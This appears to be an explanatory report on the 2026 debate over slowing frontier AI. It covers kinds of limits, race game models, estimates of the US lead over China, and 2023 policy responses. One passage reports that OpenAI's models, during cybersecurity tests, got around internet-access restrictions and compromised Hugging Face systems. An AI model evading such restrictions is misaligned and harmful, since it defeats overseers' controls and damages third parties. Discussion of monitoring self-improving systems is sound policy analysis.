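# Slowing AI or staying ahead: what governments have said, and who sets limits on the pace of development

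## Kinds of limit and who can set them

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Donald Trump refused. He told reporters the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

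### Frontier models and the companies that build them

The argument is about frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Such a model can write text and code, produce images and operate a computer. It contains a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model huge quantities of data, repeatedly comparing its output with a target and adjusting the weights slightly to bring the two closer. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do this arithmetic, and developers get it from specialised chips in data centres.

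A threshold set at the "highest level at a given time" changes over time, and legislators usually want a fixed one. State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later modification by the developer, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

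The number will become outdated. The largest training runs probably passed it in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international review of the science. The review itself, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), points to a second difficulty: recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computing when a model is used. California's count includes the refinements but not the computing during use. The legislature foresaw some of this and told a state agency to reconsider the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

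Few companies can afford to train frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the data, specialists and computing resources needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. So a handful of firms, called frontier developers here, set the pace, and each watches the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described company heads who increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but felt unable to start one alone.

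### What a limit can apply to

A limit can apply to training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it, or using it to build its successor. People on the same side of the dispute often have different stages in mind. When Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei was asking for more than this limit on release.

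The difference matters because a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. A rule that covers only release does not govern a company's own tests. California's SB 53 had already distinguished deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party, from internal use, which it covers in separate provisions. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

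A special case of internal use is using an AI system to help build its successor. OpenAI's team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to improve the training of later versions, according to a company statement in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. When each generation of AI systems helps build a more capable one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. One worry is that progress could accelerate until people can no longer follow it. Another is control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that if systems fully build their own successors, it becomes much more important that people can monitor them and shape their behaviour. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* treats whether to curb this use as the biggest question in the debate.

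### Pause, pacing, ban and review

A pause is a halt to training models above some level, for a time or until a condition is met. It is comparatively simple to enforce. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft proposals from a forecasting group, suggests that a government could order companies to use all their compute for inference (running existing models for outside customers), leaving none for training. The halt would still be slightly incomplete, because engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run the old models, and companies might stockpile data for when training resumed.

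Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he did not want training to stop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project offers several ways to control the pace. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which leaves no more than 5% for making models more capable. Safety research and capability research overlap so much that a regulator could hardly tell them apart, but a company that has to share its discoveries with competitors has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. By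 the group's own modelling, this would allow faster progress than the compute shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones, where the group thinks extra time is most useful.

People can also want the means to control the pace of AI development without wanting to use them yet. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

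A ban on AI above a set capability level has no planned end. Keep the Future Human proposes that at least the United States and China each decide not to build superintelligence, then agree on worldwide limits on the compute used to train and run models. A ban of this kind does not restrict models below the set level, so its effect depends on where the level is set and whether anyone can tell if a model exceeds it. The proposal uses compute as a proxy for capability because compute is easier to measure.

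Review before release is another kind of limit, but it doesn't set a pace. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block unsafe models. A model that passes is delayed only by the weeks of testing, and the company can train its next model in the meantime unless the rules forbid it. Review slows the frontier only if models fail or if companies hold back for fear of failing.

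### Where a limit can come from

Many of the limits in force began as company policy. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and when the company would hold back. A framework could also include a speed limit. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that a company work out how fast it could safely advance and commit to going no faster, unless keeping the commitment would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but most companies believe they are the careful ones, so they could use it often enough to leave the commitment with little effect.

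A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company with no legal penalty written into it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies made one on 29 September 2026, when they signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Other laws can give such promises some legal force. SB 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about their compliance. Developers may still change the framework if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

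A developer can set limits on its own models by contract, but those limits don't bind other developers, so a customer can buy from one of them instead. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense cancelled a $200 million deal with Anthropic because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. The department then made a deal with OpenAI for similar capabilities.

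Liability works through the courts, which can make a company pay for harm it has caused. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, cited it in arguing against the September appeal. In posts quoted by WYSO, he wrote that companies already faced "massive product-liability exposure" and did not need "anyone else's permission" to slow down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reproduces Amodei's answer that safety requires both regulation and liability. Amodei's argument is stronger. Damages come after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest where the possible harm is largest.

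An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies that the President can issue or cancel quickly. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight, and an order he signed in June 2026 let companies choose whether to submit new models for government review, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Agencies can also use powers that Congress gave them for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Garekar notes that the government had to use export law because the United States had no safety law specific to AI.

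A statute lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, but it need not be strict. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency, and the law does not name any capability at which a company must stop. In the United States, federal law can also override state law, which is called preemption. Some people also suspect that companies ask for rules because the rules suit them. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it regulates, for instance by keeping out competitors.

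Only a treaty or a looser agreement between governments could bind developers in rival countries at the same time. Each government would need to know that the others were complying. *Keep the Future Human* describes one technical aid to verification, a cryptographic proof that a particular set of code, data and compute produced a given model.

### Four questions, and an aircraft

The same questions apply to every measure, whatever its source:

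- Who decides where the limit lies and when it applies?
- Who checks whether the company is keeping to it?
- Who can compel a company that does not?
- Who can undo it?

A limit is binding if someone other than the company can enforce it and the company cannot drop it on its own. The export-control order was binding by that test, and a safety framework by itself is not. External auditors and embedded evaluators can check on a company, but they cannot stop anything unless someone with power acts on their findings. An external auditor is an outside firm that checks whether a company's stated controls work. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company; Amodei compares the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

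Each question has an answer when a new aircraft type is approved in the United States. A manufacturer may design an airliner as it likes, but it needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides which airworthiness standards the design must meet. The manufacturer then runs the analyses, ground tests and test flights. FAA staff check the results, together with company employees whom the agency has authorised to act on its behalf. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers. The FAA can enforce its rules by fining a company, grounding a fleet, or suspending or revoking a certificate. The holder can appeal a suspension or revocation to a separate board and then to a court. Congress can change the law, but the manufacturer cannot exempt itself from any of these requirements.

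The system failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and two crashes later killed 346 people. But the agency had the power to ground the aircraft in March 2019, and it kept it out of service in the United States until November 2020.

Amodei took the FAA as a model for AI regulation, in which systems would be tested and audited before release, and the release of any that fell short could be blocked or reversed. The comparison fits release better than the earlier stages of development. A prototype aircraft needs the FAA's permission before its first test flight, whereas SB 53 requires a company to report on the risks of internal use but not to get permission. An AI system used internally can also help design its successor, which a prototype aircraft can't do. And aviation has standards that engineers know how to test. The AI Futures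 Project cites the FAA's limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure condition, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. It compares this with an illustrative limit for AI developers of about 1% a month, for a disaster far worse than a crash, and thinks even that might be extremely difficult to meet.

### What a country can lead in

Opponents of a slowdown mostly argue that a country which slows its AI development will be overtaken by a rival that does not. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN in September 2026, "China will overlap us." The argument assumes that the country has a lead, but leading can mean having the most capable models, the best chips, the most data centres or the most widely used AI. A measure that ends a country's lead in one of these may leave its lead in another unchanged or even increase it.

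Amodei's case depends on distinguishing a lead in chips from a lead in models. Hürriyet Daily News reported that he wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China and stronger protection against theft, so that American companies can slow model development and still stay ahead. A lead in chips is hard to copy quickly, but a lead in models is easier to lose because a rival can steal the weights or train its own model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project concludes that slower American progress would also slow China, because China would have less to copy.

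Pursuing leadership in use can have the opposite effect. The White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, from July 2025, aims to get other countries to adopt American technology, including chips. Every advanced chip sold abroad adds to that adoption but also gives the buyer some capacity to train its own models. Slowing training need not reduce use. If a rule reserved 70% of compute for outside customers, American companies would improve their models more slowly but might well serve more people with their existing ones.

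## The race argument and its models

Mike Johnson's warning about China is a short form of an argument with three premises:

- The country that wins the race in AI gains a great deal.
- The rival will not slow down.
- Slowing down would cost the leader its lead.

Therefore the leader should not slow down. In most versions the lead in question is a lead in models.

The case that winning the race would bring a large prize is mostly military. In "The Free World Must Prevail" (*Situational Awareness*, 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work, would give its owner a decisive advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that Washington expects whoever controls the most advanced systems to dominate for years. Supporting this view requires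 showing that a country can turn a lead of some months into lasting power, and the evidence is indirect because nobody has built superintelligence. A rival that gets the same system half a year later may still have time to defend itself, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) think that racers may overestimate what they would win.

Whether China would slow depends on what its government and companies plan. The head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, an example that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That is evidence of one company's ambition, and Beijing could still restrain it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that only Washington appears so far to be promoting the idea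 of a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If so, people who assume that China will not slow could help to make that true.

Whether slowing down would lose the lead depends on how large the lead is and how fast it would shrink. Researchers have measured the size of the lead fairly often.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if racing is less dangerous than coming second. A country that finishes first with a system it cannot control may be worse off than one that loses to a careful rival.

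### A game for two players

A small example shows how much depends on this assumption. The United States and China each choose to pause or to race. The first number in each cell is the US payoff and the second is China's.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at this stage. If China pauses, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same holds for China, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the same structure in the usual argument for racing.

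Now suppose a country racing alone might lose control of what it builds, and this danger cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. Let *p* be the probability that the other side pauses. Pausing is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better when *p* is above one half.

The trust required depends on how bad the danger is. If the payoff from racing against a pauser is *x*, and *p* is the probability that the other side will pause, pausing is better when *p* exceeds 1/(4 − *x*). Each side must be 67% confident that the other will pause if *x* is 2.5, but only 33% confident if *x* is 1. If *x* is 3 or above, no amount of confidence is enough. Below 3, anything that lets each country check on the other, such as verification, can change which choice is sensible. If the danger also pushed the payoff from mutual racing below 0, each country would do better to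 pause even if it knew that the other was racing.

### Racing to the precipice

In the example, a country either races or pauses. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets competitors choose how careful to be. Each of *n* teams gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

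A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

The model covers three states of knowledge. For two teams with the maximum enmity and µ = 2, it gives a zero probability of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The probability is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

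The reason is that a team with more knowledge can better judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows nothing about its position expects to win half the time. Cutting precautions would make it slightly more likely to win but would make every win more dangerous, which is not worthwhile at these values. A team that knows it is weak rarely wins when it is careful, so it has less to lose by being careless. When everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. The leader has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake by cutting its own further. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader that is at least 1 ahead can choose complete safety and still win.

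Less enmity lowers the risk. With *e* at 0.5, the 33% chance of disaster falls to 19% and the 42% chance to 23%. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five bitter rivals instead of two, the chance of disaster is 60% even under complete ignorance.

The result on knowledge is a problem for anyone who wants governments to monitor each other's AI programmes, since monitoring could reveal that a race is close. But the teams in this model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Two other assumptions matter for the present dispute. The model assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others', so a team that is behind cannot copy the leader. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than defeat by a hated rival, although many people who fear superintelligence think a disaster could be far worse.

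### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues drop the second of these restrictions. They work at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions; the institute published a statement in October 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and four parameters:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
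- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* can be much larger.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how unsure people are about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

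In this model, each state decides once whether to pause or race. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and faces no risk if it paused. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

Four outcomes are possible. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause and race if it expected the other to race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In the two-player example, the payoff of 4 produced Preemption and the payoff of 2 produced Trust.

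For equally capable rivals, the published formulas give these values of *C* at which the outcome changes:

| Assumptions | Preemption gives way to Trust | Trust gives way to Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, two states will race if they think losing control would be only as bad as a safe win is good. If they think it would be five times as bad, they can agree to pause, provided each believes the other will do so. If they think it would be ten times as bad, each will pause whether or not it believes the other will.

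With a capability gap of Δ = 0.2 and the other values as in the top row, both states race if *C* is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the result is Subversion, the situation that defenders of the race argument fear. The frontrunner's chance of winning drops from 88% to 62% when it pauses alone. It still prefers to pause, because at these values of *C* it values a safe win so much more than a risky one.

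The model assumes that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. This is an important assumption in favor of pausing, and it makes a pause in the model more like slower development with safety research certain to succeed than like a ban. Roussel and colleagues also point out that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue that perceived danger is rising. Their evidence includes opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but Trump has revoked that order, so it is poor evidence of what the US government perceives now.

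Different assumptions can reverse the result. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. A result like this is possible if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. One country's restraint then wouldn't make the disaster less likely, so the size of the disaster wouldn't affect the choice. The models therefore differ more over whether one country can reduce the danger by holding back alone than over how bad a catastrophe would be.

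### How far ahead the United States is

Most measurements express the gap in months. If the best Chinese model in August performs as well as the best American model did in January, China is seven months behind.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Since 2023 every leading model on it has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the benchmark tasks it completed correctly. It fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that were not public. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months.

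Several measurements of the gap from the summer of 2026 were smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. Both estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a reasonable but inexact substitute for comparing the two countries.

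Bloomberg Intelligence found an even narrower gap in October. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public test, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The difference was 3%, down from 9% in May. But a difference in scores can't be converted directly into months of lead, and models that score alike on one test can score very differently on another.

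Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its own index so that tests with private questions or withheld answers made up 60% of it. The revision widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from three points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests deserve more weight. The gap also varied by task. Kimi scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks where the leader scored 63%, but it came first on a test of work in a computer terminal.

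Cybersecurity shows the same contrast between tests. The earlier Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that K3's maker chose to publish, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 averaged 17 steps of a simulated 32-step network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. By late November, Ahmed was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the overall gap could grow to nine months.

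Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate for released models, though four or eight would also be defensible. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models.

### How long a six-month lead would last

Today's gap between American and Chinese models is the result of both countries working at full speed. The more useful question is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, according to *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026).

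Suppose that the United States and China each normally produce a new generation of models every six months, and that the United States is six months ahead. The United States then begins holding each generation back for three months, about as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November, and starts on the next generation only after the wait. American generations now arrive every nine months and Chinese ones every six, so the lead falls to three months after one American generation and disappears after two, a year and a half from the start. If generations normally came every three months, the lead would also disappear after two American generations, but that would take only a year.

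If the company can instead train its next model during the wait, the delay doesn't accumulate. Its lead in released models drops from six months to three and stays there, while its lead in internal models remains six months.

It also changes if China learns by copying. The main method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers. Suppose China can match each American generation six months after its actual release by copying, or 12 months after its originally scheduled release by working alone. China takes whichever route is quicker.

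| Generation since the waits began | Month of US release | US lead if China keeps its present pace | US lead if China relies on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 18 | none | 6 months |
| 3 | 27 | 3 months behind | 3 months |
| 4 | 36 | 6 months behind | none |

When the follower copies the leader, the lead lasts three years instead of a year and a half, because a slower leader also slows its follower for the first two generations. A rival that could only copy would always be six months behind.

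The 12 months have some basis in published estimates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind now and 13 to 14 if it couldn't follow the United States closely. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about 13 months if China had only its computing power to rely on, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. ChinaTalk also refers to the institute's work, so the two estimates may not be independent. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

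*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes this, arguing that copied answers are a good way to get a model started on reasoning but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. If so, China's own pace is faster than assumed in the table, and the lead would run out sooner.

American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic's new defences have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In the example, a complete end to copying would raise the lead to 12 months. Every wait, from the first, would then shorten the lead by three months, so it would still run out with the fourth generation but would be larger until then. Blocking could also push Chinese developers towards more original work. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already banned his AI division from distilling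 other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that copying might keep closing the gap but would rarely let the company pull ahead.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. This is partly because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than that share suggests. Milder measures would use up far less of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules then under discussion would use up perhaps 1 or 2% of it. That estimate covers duties such as testing, so it doesn't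 show how much of the lead a repeated three-month wait would use up.

### Getting ahead in order to slow down

Some people want a lead because it would give the leader room to slow down. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China, and should therefore make it as large as possible. Anthropic had argued in May that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, also thinks that every month of lead matters for safety, since the greatest risks come from a tight race. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this view, because in it the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, provided everyone can see who is ahead.

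Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. America's present lead of six months is too short to allow even one extra year if China keeps its current pace. His plan therefore needs a larger lead, a China that slows when America does, or an agreement between the two.

David Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate. The United States, he said in remarks quoted by 80,000 Hours, is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. On that view, a country should protect its lead and can always benefit from a larger one. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, suspects that no lead will ever seem sufficient. Evaluations have kept showing China behind, yet people in Washington then point to other Chinese advantages, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity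 as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for computing. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer.

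## 2023 and 2024: calls to pause and the first official answers

The first widely signed call for a slowdown was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The institute, a think tank, asked every AI company to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

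The pause had to be public and verifiable, and all the main developers had to take part. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit how companies applied them. The institute also wanted governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and make companies liable for harm.

The letter did not explain how to tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, or how anyone would know that a company had stopped. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the computing power used in training. It offered little on verification beyond the letter's general request for tracking. The institute's staff believed that the companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop while others went on, which is the prisoner's dilemma again,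 and that a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure.

The institute was also optimistic in thinking that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so a foreign developer that kept working could have come close to GPT-4 by the end of the pause. The pause would have barred that developer from going past GPT-4 too, but nobody had the means to enforce the limit.

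### How companies and politicians replied

No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May he told the Senate that the company had no plans to start training one in the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). The company with the best-known model was therefore doing roughly what the institute had asked, though for its own reasons. But OpenAI could change its plans at any time, and Google was developing Gemini, its most powerful system up to then.

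At the same Senate hearing, Altman supported the idea of a national AI regulator, according to *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* quotes Senator Cory Booker as saying, "There's no enforcement body to enforce a pause," and Congress did not create one.

Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence, 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for any work to stop. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the March letter signed this one.

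A group of Members of the European Parliament (2023) promised rules for the most general models within the AI Act, which they were then drafting, and called for a world summit. SiliconANGLE reported that they rejected some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. The Act later became law, and Britain convened a summit.

The institute went further in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on development until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, over four times as many as signed the letter.

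### Could anyone have used the time?

Dario Amodei did not sign the 2023 call for a pause, and in his September 2026 essay he still thought a pause would have made little sense then. He argued that the models of the day could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control later systems, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants a slowdown because current models show the behaviour that researchers need to study.

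This is a good objection to pausing for the sake of laboratory research, but a weaker one to the rest of the institute's programme. Nobody needs a capable model to set up a regulator, train auditors or learn how to measure a company's use of computing power. Governments that had begun this work in 2023 would have been better equipped in 2026. But the institute conceded that it would take longer than six months, and starting it didn't strictly require a pause.

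Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and other AI ethics researchers objected for a different reason. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, they argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future threats and ignored existing misuse of AI. The institute answered that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, and that work on one kind of harm did not rule out work on the other.

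### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

- search their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using outside experts as well as their own staff (a practice called red-teaming);
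- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from thieves, including thieves on the payroll;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, with the results of safety tests;
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
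- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful than any model then on the market, including GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute had set almost the same threshold, but it wanted companies to temporarily stop training such models, while the White House wanted them tested before release. None of the eight promises covers what a company must do if a test goes badly.

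Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best one (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Under the July 2023 wording, a company well behind the frontier could have kept releasing new models without having to test any of them.

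The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden then issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping amateurs make weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

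A company had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how the training and weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each one. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so the government would learn where a reportable model could be trained even before a company announced one.

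The reporting rules were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information. Biden could therefore make companies report without waiting for Congress. Requiring a licence to train or release a model would have needed a different legal basis, which Congress had not created. The rules did not allow the department to refuse, delay or withdraw a model, so a company that reported an alarming test result had met its obligation and could carry on. The order did ask the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

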